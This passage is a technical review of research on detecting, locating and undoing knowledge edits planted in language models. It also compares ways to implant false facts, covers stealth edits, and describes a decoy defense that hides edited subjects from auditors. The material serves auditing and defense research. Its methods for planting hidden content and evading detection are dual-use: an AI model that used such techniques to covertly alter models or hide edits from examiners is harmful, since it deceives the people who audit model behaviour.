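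Output probabilities are a weaker sign of an edit when the editor also changes the model's confidence in other facts. MEND, for example, also raised the probabilities of unedited answers. The detector that used only probabilities caught 96 percent of MEND's CounterFact edits to GPT-J, but its precision was 63.5 percent, which implies that it also flagged about 55 percent of the unedited facts. Probabilities changed least after MALMEN edits.

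The hidden states also contain some information about where the edit is. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression on each layer's activations for the ROME and MEMIT edits. Detection rose above chance at the edited layers or shortly afterward, but it worked best in later layers and usually declined slightly at the last one. The first layer where detection works, rather than the layer where it works best, is therefore a clue to the edit's location. Finding that layer requires a set of facts that the examiner already knows to be edited.

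### Less training data and unfamiliar models

Some detectors needed very few training examples. Using only probabilities as features, a detector of ROME edits to GPT-J on ZSRE reached an F1 of 94.5 with ten training facts and 96.2 with 300. A classifier can hardly learn more than a cutoff on a few probabilities from ten examples, so it probably detects these edits mostly by their high confidence. MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL were harder to detect. With ten examples, the F1 was 61.5 on ZSRE and 50.9 on CounterFact, and it took about 150 examples to exceed 70 on both.

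An examiner of a suspicious model usually has no confirmed edits to train a detector on. But if the original base model is available, the examiner can edit it, train a detector on those edits and apply the detector to the suspicious model. The researchers simulated this by training on edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and testing on edited versions of the same models that had also been instruction-tuned. With both kinds of features, F1 was 91 to 95 for ROME edits and 71 to 79 for MEMIT edits. Holmov and colleagues found that edits of many facts rely on a shared mechanism, which may be why a detector trained on some edits recognizes others.

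Probabilities alone were less reliable across models. For ROME edits on ZSRE, F1 fell from 92.3 in GPT-2 XL to 73.4 in its instruction-tuned version, mostly because of false alarms. Further training can change a model's overall confidence, so a cutoff that suits one version may not suit another.

The researchers then changed the dataset as well as the model. F1 stayed between 83 and 91 for ROME and between 70 and 77 for MEMIT. For MALMEN, detectors trained on ZSRE and tested on CounterFact scored only 26 and 7. All these tests assume the examiner knows which base model and editing method to imitate.

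### An edit, or just a confident answer?

A classifier could do well on such tests without detecting anything specific to editing, because the facts chosen for editing might differ from the others in topic or some other way. To check this, the researchers trained the same classifiers on the same facts, using features from the unedited models. F1 was between 46 and 51, about what guessing would give, so the classifiers could not tell the two groups apart until the edits had been made.

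False answers don't explain why edits can be detected either, at least on ZSRE. Before editing, GPT-J scored 28 percent on the answers that the edits were about to write and 26 percent on unrelated questions. These scores would be unlikely to be so close if the new answers were false, so the ZSRE edits probably wrote mostly true ones. Yet GPT-J's edits were easier to detect on ZSRE than on CounterFact, where the new answers are false.

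It is harder to rule out that the detector is picking up the model's confidence. The researchers kept only edits that had made the new object the model's top answer, but they describe no similar filter for the unedited facts. Since GPT-J answered only about a quarter of the unrelated ZSRE questions correctly, many of the comparisons were probably between a confident edited answer and an unconfident unedited one. A detector that separates confident answers from unconfident ones might also flag unedited facts that the model learned well in training.

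The most relevant control pairs each edited fact with an unedited one that has the same object. If an edit had moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, for example, the detector would also be tested on the unedited fact that Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin. For MEMIT edits of GPT-J on ZSRE, this control lowered the detector's F1 from 88.7 to 71.3. Recall stayed at about 90 percent, so the drop came from false alarms. The published scores imply that the share of unedited facts flagged as edited rose from about 13 percent in the ordinary test to about 64 percent in this one. On CounterFact, F1 fell less, from 77.9 to 72.8.

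Even when an edited and an unedited answer share an object, the model may be more confident in one than the other. A better control would match the answers by probability, but *Has this Fact been Edited?* reports no such test. The evidence shows that editing creates the signal, but the signal may be little more than unusual confidence.

### Identifying the type of edit

In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers could identify what kind of content an edit had added. The classifiers had to choose among no edit and five types of edit (factual updates, misinformation, offensive content, bias and harmful advice). The researchers edited four models with up to 13 billion parameters, using three methods: fine-tuning one MLP layer; GRACE, which stores new answers in an added lookup table; and UnKE, which retrains part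 of a layer. Five of the classifiers used hidden states, and three used the prompt and the model's answer, with or without probabilities. The average F1 was 74.5 percent.

Much of this success probably comes from the subject matter. A classifier given only the text of the prompt and answer averaged 77.5 percent across the models and editors, slightly better than the overall average. When an edit works, the answer may show that the content is offensive or biased. But the classifiers also did well when the edits failed. UnKE edits of GPT-2 XL produced the intended answer only 1.4 percent of the time, no more often than the unedited model did. Logistic regression on hidden states still identified the type of edit with an F1 of 81 percent.

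In Li and colleagues' tests, GRACE edits carried over to rephrased questions only 3 to 4 percent of the time, but the classifiers did about as well on those questions as on the originals. Li and colleagues suggest that failed edits still leave traces in the model. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers respond to the question's topic. A question about committing tax fraud may be enough to suggest harmful advice, whether or not anyone has edited the answer.

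The strongest evidence comes from applying the trained classifiers to unedited models. The published F1 scores for this test, mostly below 10 percent, exaggerate the classifiers' failure because they average over several edit types that were absent from the test. Recalculating recall for the one correct label, "not edited", shows that the classifiers still recognized fewer than half of the answers as unedited in 21 of 24 tests. They may help to sort edits by content once someone has found them, but they can't be trusted to establish that an edit exists.

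### Unseen editors and inconspicuous edits

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar detector for GPT-2 XL. The detector found ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but it had to be trained separately for each editing method and did not generalize well to unseen ones.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic about unseen editors, but their results depend heavily on the direction of transfer. Their best text-and-probability classifier scored between 76 and 80 percent when they trained it on GRACE edits and tested it on fine-tuned ones. In the opposite direction, it scored between 8 and 55 percent. Even the high scores are weak evidence that the classifier detects a general sign of editing, since a classifier that relies on subject matter would also transfer between editors.

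A detector that needs no training avoids this problem. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses only the released model, without known edits or the original weights. Its average F1 was 84.2 percent across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, a relative improvement of 26 percent over the strongest alternative. The study leaves out edits made by fine-tuning, so the method can't be treated as a test for every kind of weight change.

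*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes edits designed to change a model's response to a single chosen prompt and are extremely difficult to find by conventional testing. No published detector appears to have been tested on them. The detectors described above might miss such an edit even if the examiner suspected the right fact, because a paraphrase of the chosen prompt might not trigger it.

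In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that existing detectors have already identified the edited facts that their method should reverse. This assumption is reasonable for studying reversal, but current detectors cannot reliably identify edited facts in a model with an unknown history.

### Recognizing an edit is not the same as discovering one

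All these detectors start from a prompt about a particular fact, so an examiner needs a list of possibly edited facts. Even a perfect detector of this kind will miss an edited fact that is not on the list. Youssef and colleagues call the assumption that an examiner has such a list "highly impractical", and they infer edits from the weights instead.

Making the list longer creates another problem. Suppose, with made-up round numbers, that an examiner checks 100,000 facts, of which 10 are edited. The detector flags 95 percent of edited facts and 5 percent of unedited ones:

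$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \qquad\qquad 0.05 \times 99{,}990 \approx 5{,}000$$

The examiner correctly flags 9 or 10 edited facts and wrongly flags about 5,000 unedited ones, so only about one flagged fact in 500 is edited. The same detector would have a precision of 95 percent on a test set that was half edited and half unedited. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but unedited facts are far more common on the long list.

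Real detectors would have the same problem. The best result in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, for ROME edits of GPT-J on ZSRE, implies a false alarm rate of about 1.4 percent, which would produce about 1,400 false alarms here. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent for false alarms to be no more common than hits. A balanced test set with a few hundred unedited facts is too small to measure a rate that low.

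The detector in the example would still narrow the search from 100,000 candidates to about 5,000, and it would probably miss at most one edited fact. The examiner would then need a second test, preferably one whose false alarms have a different cause, because another detector based on confidence would tend to flag the same well-known facts.

General benchmark scores are unlikely to make an examiner suspect an edit. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to add misinformation to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2 to 61.1 percent.

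## Finding and undoing an edit from the weights

Detectors that test one suspected fact at a time can't help an examiner who doesn't suspect any particular fact, but inspecting the weights might, because a locate-then-edit method always writes its update in the same algebraic form. How much the examiner can recover depends on whether they have only the edited model, the original model as well, or a list of edited facts.

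### Reading the edited object from the matrix

Youssef and colleagues start with the least information. Their examiner has the edited model and the matrix that the edit changed, but not the original matrix or any part of the edited fact. Their method, EditScope, trains one layer of the model so that the model names the edited object. The input is always the same five new tokens, whose embeddings start as random numbers. For each training example, the researchers insert a different edited matrix. Without changing the inserted matrix, they train the layer until the model outputs the object that this edit wrote, such as "Rome".

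They trained on 600 matrices, each with one edit, from 20 CounterFact relations. They tested on 300 other matrices from the same relations and 330 from 11 relations not used in training. For ROME, they trained the other weights of the edited layer. For editors that change several layers, they trained the layer just before the edited ones. The table gives the percentage of edited objects that the model named correctly.

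| Editor | Model | Relations seen in training | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

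For ROME edits, training an earlier layer worked about as well, but training a later one worked less well the further it was from the edit. This may be because the trained layer learns to produce an input that draws the most prominent value out of the matrix, which it can only do from a position before the matrix. Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the overconfidence of edited models, and the failure on AlphaEdit to its weaker imprint of the edited object. EditScope therefore seems to measure how prominent an edit is, and it fails on editors that leave a less prominent trace, even when the training examples come from the same editor.

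The tests on unseen relations are easier than they look. Several CounterFact relations have cities, countries or languages as answers, so an unseen relation can still have an answer that appeared in training.

Making the 600 training matrices also requires the original matrix, which the stated assumptions don't allow, because each one is the original plus one update. An examiner who had the original could subtract it from the suspect matrix instead. An examiner without it could make the training edits on top of the suspect matrix, but every training matrix would then contain the unknown edit as well as a known one, a case that Youssef and colleagues don't test. The training set also has no unedited matrices, so EditScope would output an object even for an unedited matrix.

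The examiner therefore first has to find the edited layer. Every row of a rank-one update is a positive or negative multiple of the same vector. In the GPT models, more than 80 percent of the rows had the same sign, so the edit pushed most rows of the matrix in the same direction and made them more alike. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between pairs of rows rose from about 0.0001 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation, which made the edited matrix easy to distinguish from those in other layers. In Llama 3, the signs were evenly split and the similarity did not rise, so this check can't find the edited layer.

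The edited matrix also contains some information about the relation. Youssef and colleagues compressed each matrix to 50 numbers and trained a logistic regression to choose among 30 relations. The classifier was right 65 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL, 57 percent for GPT-J and 27 percent for Llama 3, while random guessing would be right less than 4 percent of the time. ROME's key doesn't depend on the relation, so this information must come from the value vector or from the kind of subject that usually goes with a relation. An examiner who knew the object was "Rome" and the relation was "located in" still wouldn't know that the edit was about the Eiffel Tower.

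### Removing an edit without the original weights

The same researchers also try to undo edits, again using only the edited matrix. They use the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components,

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

where the input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions $u_i$, and the strengths $\sigma_i$ are in decreasing order. If the update is much stronger than anything the matrix held before, it should nearly coincide with the top component. Dropping the top $k$ components would then remove the edit without any training, unlike the shared mask of Holmov and colleagues.

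A small example shows when this works. Let the original matrix be $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, with components of strength 3 and 1. An edit that adds 9 in the second place gives

$$\mathrm{diag}(3, 10) \;\to\; \mathrm{diag}(3, 0)$$

where the arrow stands for dropping the top component. The edit disappears, but so does the original 1, because it shared the edit's direction. An edit that adds only 1 gives

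$$\mathrm{diag}(3, 2) \;\to\; \mathrm{diag}(0, 2)$$

The top component is the original one of strength 3, so removing it destroys unrelated content and leaves the edit in place. If the edit adds 2, both strengths are 3 and the decomposition is no longer unique, because any two perpendicular directions work. When strengths are nearly equal, the decomposition can split an edit across several components.

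Real models cover the whole range. The table compares the top component with ROME's update and gives the *reversal accuracy*, the percentage of edited prompts on which the repaired model's next token matches the original model's. The tests used 310 edits per model.

| Model | Similarity of top component to update | Reversal accuracy, top component dropped | Best reversal accuracy | Components dropped for best result | Edited answer remains |
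|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 87% | 94.5% | 11 | 1% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32% | 80.0% | 14 | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below 0.77 | 32% | 62.9% | 13 | 26% |

GPT-2 XL resembles the edit of size 9. In Llama 3, as with the edit of size 1, the top component is mostly unrelated to the edit, and dropping it left the edited answer in place 95 percent of the time. Components 2 to 4 were all more similar to the update than the top one, so the edit was spread over several strong components. Dropping 15 components removed most of it.

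Youssef and colleagues chose the best $k$ using the same edits they used to report accuracy. This matters little for ROME, because dropping 15 components in every model would have given accuracies of 94, 79, 80 and 63 percent.

The bigger weakness is that the score compares only one token. Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". After the reversal it wrote "for the New York Jets", which counts as a success because both begin with "for". KL divergence is more informative because it compares all next-token probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, the divergence from the original model fell from 6.04 to 0.01, so the repair was almost complete. In Qwen2.5 it fell only from 8.99 to about 1.6.

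For other editors, the best number of components to drop is very different. Dropping one component from each changed matrix worked best for MEND edits, restoring 74 percent of answers in GPT-2 XL and 71 percent in GPT-J. For single MEMIT edits, the best results were 55 percent in Qwen2.5, with 33 components dropped from each matrix, and 75 percent in Mistral, with 54 or 56 dropped.

Undoing AlphaEdit's edits required removing 475 components in GPT-2 XL, which recovered 81 percent of the original answers, and 2,162 in Llama 3, which recovered 64 percent. These matrices have at most 1,600 and 4,096 components, so the Llama 3 repair removes more than half of the components in every edited matrix. It is doubtful that the rest of the matrix supplies the original answer. Other layers may supply it once the edited matrices contribute less. Zeroing the edited matrices would be a useful control, because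 any answer that also came back then would not depend on what the repair left in them.

Dropping components also offers a way to tell whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues gave models 100 unrelated Wikipedia excerpts, dropped between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different five-token continuations each excerpt produced. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. In Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. An examiner could try this on every layer, including in Llama 3, where the similarity of the rows doesn't reveal an edit. However, these averages don't show how often the test would wrongly flag an unedited matrix.

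### Recovering the subjects from a weight difference

An examiner who has the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones. The difference is zero everywhere except in the edited matrices, so the examiner immediately knows where the edit is and only has to find its content. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recovers much of that content. It considers an attacker who wants to learn what a developer tried to erase, but an auditor could use the same method. Either would need to know the editing algorithm and its settings, and would need an estimate of the key covariance and lists of candidate subjects and prompts that include the right ones.

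The method follows from MEMIT's formula,

$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the edited subjects and those of $R$ are the missing parts of the new values. The keys are hard to see in this form because the inverse mixes them with $C_0$. But multiplying out shows that

$$K_1^T C_0^{-1}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T) = (I + K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1)\,K_1^T$$

Multiplying on each side by the inverse of the bracketed matrix there, and then by $R$ on the left, gives

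$$\Delta = R\,(I + K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^T C_0^{-1}$$

and therefore

$$\Delta C_0 = R\,(I + K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^T$$

Every row of $\Delta C_0$ is a linear combination of the edited subjects' keys. If the keys are linearly independent and the columns of $R$ are too, then the rank of $\Delta$ equals the number of edited facts, and the rows of $\Delta C_0$ span the same space as the keys.

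For ROME the result is even simpler, because $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^T$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $k_* = (1,1)$, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update's own row, $(0.4, 1.6)$, points toward the rare key. After the correction, the row is a multiple of the edited key $(1,1)$.

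A key is not yet a name. Sun and colleagues put each candidate subject into a generic prompt such as "The mother tongue of … is", run the original model, and take the key at the subject's last token in the first edited layer. They then compute how much of this key lies in the recovered space,

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_N^T k\|}{\|k\|}$$

where the columns of $V_N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. A score of 1 means that the key lies entirely within it. For $N$ edits, the method returns the $N$ candidates with the highest scores. The generic prompt is good enough because keys depend much more on the subject than on the surrounding text.

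To find the prompt used for each edit, the method compares how uncertain the two models are. It computes the entropy $H$ of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many words are plausible and close to zero when one word dominates, and ranks candidate prompts by

$$\frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

A prompt scores 39 if the edit lowers the entropy from 4 to 0.1, but only 1 if the entropy falls from 4 to 2. Once the subject and prompt are known, running the prompt on the original model gives the answer that the edit replaced.

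The table shows the results for 100 MEMIT edits made in one batch, with 2,000 candidate subjects and 1,000 candidate prompts. Each cell gives the percentage for CounterFact, then the percentage for ZsRE. The last column counts a success if any of the 20 best prompts produces the original answer.

| Model | Subjects found from weights | Subjects found from outputs alone | Right prompt ranked first | Right prompt in top 20 | Original answer in top 20 |
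|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95 / 99 | 88 / 92 | 50 / 32 | 99 / 83 | 78 / 62 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 99 / 99 | 68 / 69 | 51 / 33 | 94 / 76 | 74 / 42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 94 / 98 | 59 / 58 | 47 / 8 | 97 / 55 | 81 / 65 |

When Sun and colleagues increased the list to 10 million names, their method's recall of subjects fell by no more than three percentage points. Once the method applied AlphaEdit's projection to the candidate keys too, it found AlphaEdit's subjects about as often as MEMIT's. An edit that EditScope can't read from the edited matrix alone is therefore easy to identify from the difference between the edited and original matrices. The method needs only a rough covariance estimate, and 100 samples were enough for MEMIT. It found the subject every time for ROME, but each of those results rests on only five edits.

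Recovering the prompt is harder, partly because an edit affects more than the requested relation. One edit changed a model's answer about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created. The correct prompt ranked 17th, behind prompts about where the band's headquarters were and where it was "developed". After the edit, the model gave a location with high confidence for all of these prompts, the same spillover that Zhang and colleagues found.

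Sun and colleagues also show how an editor can hide the subjects. The new value has to appear for the edited key, but many different updates can achieve this. In the two-dimensional example, the update

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

adds $(2,0)$ to the output for $(1,1)$, just as ROME's update does, so the edited matrix again returns $(3,1)$. Multiplying this update by $C$ gives a row of $(8, 0)$, so the method would report the key $(1,0)$ and name another subject. Their defense mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update in this way while keeping its effect on the edited keys. For 100 MEMIT edits of Llama 3, the true subjects' average rank among the 2,000 candidates went from 51, about the best possible, to 394. The edits still succeeded 96 percent of the time. The decoys paid for this, as the model's accuracy on facts about them fell from 51 to 36 percent.

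### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Dropping the top components removes every edit in a matrix, including corrections the model's owner may want to keep. Jiang and colleagues developed a method for reversing only selected edits. It uses the edited model and a list of the facts to reverse, without the original weights or any information about the other edits.

The method takes the top 256 components of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, or the top 512 in larger models. It scales each entry of their input and output vectors by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, then restores each vector to its old length and rebuilds the matrix. Because the original model isn't available as a training target, the method trains the gates to match the edited model with all of these top components removed. The training prompts are paraphrases of the selected facts. A penalty discourages changes to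 the matrix's output at tokens other than the subject's last one.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits in each model and then reversed 50. They compared the result with a simple alternative, using AlphaEdit to edit the same 50 facts back toward the stand-in's answers. In the table, "reversed" is the percentage of the 50 facts chosen for reversal on which the model's next token matches the original model's, and "kept" is the percentage of the other 50 on which it matches the edited model's.

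| Dataset | Editor | Model | Reversed, gates | Reversed, re-editing | Kept, gates | Kept, re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | ROME | GPT-2 XL | 96 | 85 | 74 | 85 |
| CounterFact | ROME | Mistral 7B | 84 | 81 | 90 | 94 |
| CounterFact | ROME | Llama 3 8B | 76 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 59 | 55 | 77 |
| ZsRE | ROME | GPT-2 XL | 97 | 99 | 77 | 47 |
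| ZsRE | ROME | Llama 3 8B | 73 | 61 | 87 | 86 |
| ZsRE | MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 47 | 38 | 49 | 47 |

The gates can separate edits, but they aren't consistently better than re-editing the facts back to their original values. On CounterFact, re-editing preserved more of the other edits in every row of the table. On ZsRE in GPT-2 XL, the gates preserved clearly more. When only one fact had to be reversed, re-editing usually left nearly all the other edits intact.

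Multi-layer edits were harder to separate. In GPT-J, after MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the share of selected facts for which the model gave the original next token rose only from 35 to 40 percent, and the model lost 42 percent of the edits that should have remained. Removing all the top components did no better on the selected facts, so the stand-in was already a poor approximation of the original model.

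The scores above come from paraphrases, which were also used to train the gates. The reversal worked much less often on the prompts used to make the ROME edits. It restored the original next token for 59 percent of the selected CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL, 49 percent in Mistral and 46 percent in Llama 3. These rates are far above the edited models' 0 to 5 percent, but around half of the selected edits still affected the prompts used to make them.

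The results are weaker evidence than they seem for Jiang and colleagues' view that each edit occupies a small, separable part of the top components. In GPT-2 XL, they trained about two million gates on 50 facts, and an intervention this flexible could succeed without finding where each edit is. When they left out the penalty on other tokens, the share of other ROME edits that survived in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact fell from 74 to 23 percent, about the same share as when they removed all the top components. Much of the selectivity therefore comes from knowing in advance that these editors write at the subject's last token.

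### Unknown editors, many edits and further training

All of these methods rely on features that the editing formula creates, such as an unusually strong component, a low-rank difference or a change tied to one token. Facts learned in training may have none of these features. High scores therefore show that an examiner can recognize this kind of update, and would carry over to other planted changes only if they shared those features.

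An unknown editor causes a different problem for each method. Youssef and colleagues trained and tested EditScope on the same editor each time, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar one is unknown. Dropping components needs no training, but the examiner has to choose how many to drop without seeing the original answers. In GPT-J, dropping two components restored 73 percent of answers after ROME edits but only 11 percent after MEND edits. An examiner who guessed the wrong editor could do more harm than good. Recovering subjects works only if the update was built from their keys, and the decoy defense shows that a small change to the formula can break this link.

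With many edits, the results depend on what the examiner has access to. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch, the best reversal accuracy from dropping components was 59 percent in GPT-J, 67 percent in Mistral and 47 percent in Qwen2.5. This was somewhat worse than for single edits in the two models where both were tested. AlphaEdit results barely changed. Recovering subjects from the weight difference still had a recall of at least 94 percent after ten successive batches of 100 edits.

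That method is limited by the size of the weight matrix. The rank of the difference can't exceed the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. With more edits than that, the rank no longer equals the number of edits, and the rows of $\Delta C_0$ can't span all the keys. EditScope has a more immediate limit, because each of its training examples contains only one edit and has one object as the answer.

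None of the three papers tests the effect of further training after the edit. The formulas suggest that recovering subjects would suffer first. Ordinary training changes a matrix in many directions, so the difference from the original would no longer have low rank, and the examiner could not simply count the edits. The covariance correction could increase the error, because it magnifies changes along the directions that ordinary text uses most. In the two-dimensional example, suppose later training adds 0.4 to the upper left entry of the update. The corrected row becomes $(3.2, 1.6)$ instead of $(1.6, 1.6)$, so a small change in the weights moves the recovered key well away from the direction of $(1,1)$.

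Light training might interfere less with dropping the top components in a model like GPT-2 XL, where the edit is much stronger than everything else in the matrix and would probably stay at the top. There is less reason to expect this in Llama 3, where the edit is already mixed with other strong components. EditScope would have to handle changes in both the edited matrix and the layers around it, and its training examples include neither.

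## Edits compared with other ways of planting the same content

An examiner who recovers an edit from the weights has recognized the form of the update as well as its content. To learn how much the form matters, researchers can plant the same content in several ways and run the same tests on each model. *Believe It or Not* compares edits, prompts and training in this way, but it measures how firmly a planted fact is established in a model, not how easily a tool can find it.

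### Twenty-four false facts, planted three ways

The researchers chose 24 facts at four levels of plausibility. Nine are egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Five are subtle, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The other ten concern news events, five from before the model's training data ended and five from after. For each fact they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true.

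The researchers planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For editing, they used AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) and kept the most effective one. For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. The generated documents for one fact totaled about 20 million tokens.

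The first tests measured generality. If the planted fact is that cakes bake at 450°F, the model should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and SDF models generally used the planted facts in such tasks, though they used egregious ones less. Edited models mostly did not use the planted facts. Another planted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the prompted and SDF models both cited the invented discoverer of this effect. The edited model mentioned Fibonacci price levels, which real traders also use, but nothing specific to the planted story.

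The meaning of a low score depends on the scoring rules. In the test on causal implications, an answer that didn't mention the false fact usually counted as belief in the truth. In the estimation test, the researchers classed such answers as ambiguous and excluded them. An edited model could therefore do badly on the causal implications test without rejecting the planted fact, because the edit never influenced its answer.

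Edited and prompted models also did poorly at maintaining planted claims when challenged. In one example, the system prompt told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false. The edited model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected an abortion amendment in 2022, while the SDF model still answered that it had passed by the planted margin of 52 to 48 percent. The example doesn't show that the challenge changed the edited model's answer, since the model would have answered the same way if the edit had never implanted the claim.

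SDF models usually kept their planted beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model. Letting Qwen3 32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens also made little difference. The egregious facts held up less well. For example, a model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the models' activations for 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics. In both prompted and SDF models, the probe classified the planted answer as true and the real one as false for most facts. The paper's discussion of this test does not cover the edited models.

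A stricter probe, run on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts planted by SDF, could use any direction that separated planted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Some of its success may come from the style of the SDF documents. The probe's direction overlaps with features that respond to "normal" or conventional things, and the documents use words for surprise unusually often.

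### Was the test fair to editing?

AlphaEdit requires a subject, an original object and a new object, so the researchers split each story into single-sentence claims and had Claude rewrite them in that form. For example, one rewrite changed the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F.

Many claims don't fit the subject-relation-object form well. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding that information before the subject changes the key. The researchers tried several rewriting prompts and got the best results with short subjects and objects placed close together. Giving AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve results.

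The editing formula creates a further difficulty that better wording may not solve. A story often makes several claims about one subject, so their keys will be similar. Suppose two claims have the same key $k$ but need the values $v_1$ and $v_2$. A least-squares edit that minimizes

$$\|W'k - v_1\|^2 + \|W'k - v_2\|^2$$

gives $W'k = \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2)$. If the values are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, the edited matrix returns $(2,2)$, which matches neither. *Believe It or Not* doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit the paper's observation that editing often planted one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

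SDF also had an advantage in its training material. Training on paraphrases of the story worked about as well as training on varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much less well on the generality tests. Varied documents mention the fact in many settings, so they include examples of it being applied. The edits included no comparable material.

The low rank of an edit is probably not the main obstacle. SDF with a rank-one LoRA adapter planted facts firmly after ten passes through the documents, although after one pass it did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapter. But such adapters normally change matrices in many layers, so this doesn't show that a rank-one change to a single matrix would be enough.

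The comparison is reasonable for choosing a method to plant a complicated story. It is less informative about planting a single association, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Simpler content would probably narrow the gap but not close it, because single edits also carry over poorly to related facts. Holmov and colleagues attribute this to suppression of the original fact.

### Does the paper describe AlphaEdit correctly?

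The paper's appendix describes AlphaEdit differently from the method Fang and colleagues published. According to the appendix, AlphaEdit updates the MLP's up-projection, the first of its two matrices, but Fang and colleagues update the second. The appendix also describes computing the null space from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text, whereas Fang and colleagues used the keys of 100,000 facts. Finally, it describes collecting activations for the original object, which does not appear in AlphaEdit's formula.

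The difference in sample size may not matter, because one text sample can supply many keys. Editing the first matrix would be a serious difference, because AlphaEdit's formula would not produce the intended MLP output there. The appendix may have named the wrong matrix, but if the experiments did edit the first one, they tested a method other than AlphaEdit.

The paper's evaluations do not include a standard rewriting test, which would show whether the single-sentence edits worked at all. Fang and colleagues reported results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, not the 70-billion-parameter model used here, and Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit can fail on a new model for technical reasons. Some of the edited models' poor results could therefore come from failed edits.

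### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

SDF plants facts more firmly than editing, but it can also make them easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty held false facts planted by SDF. The others gave harmful advice, concealed a secret word or had a hidden liking for cats.

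They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

They then translated this vector into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a simple prompt and records the words the model predicts. Depending on the kind of organism and the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote made its text resemble the training data. For example, a model trained on false baking facts answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

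An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The two highest grades required specific facts about the training. The first agent reached one of those grades for 30 percent of the organisms, and the second for 1 percent.

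Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. All the training texts share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they replaced the activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's, all three models tested got worse at predicting the training texts, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

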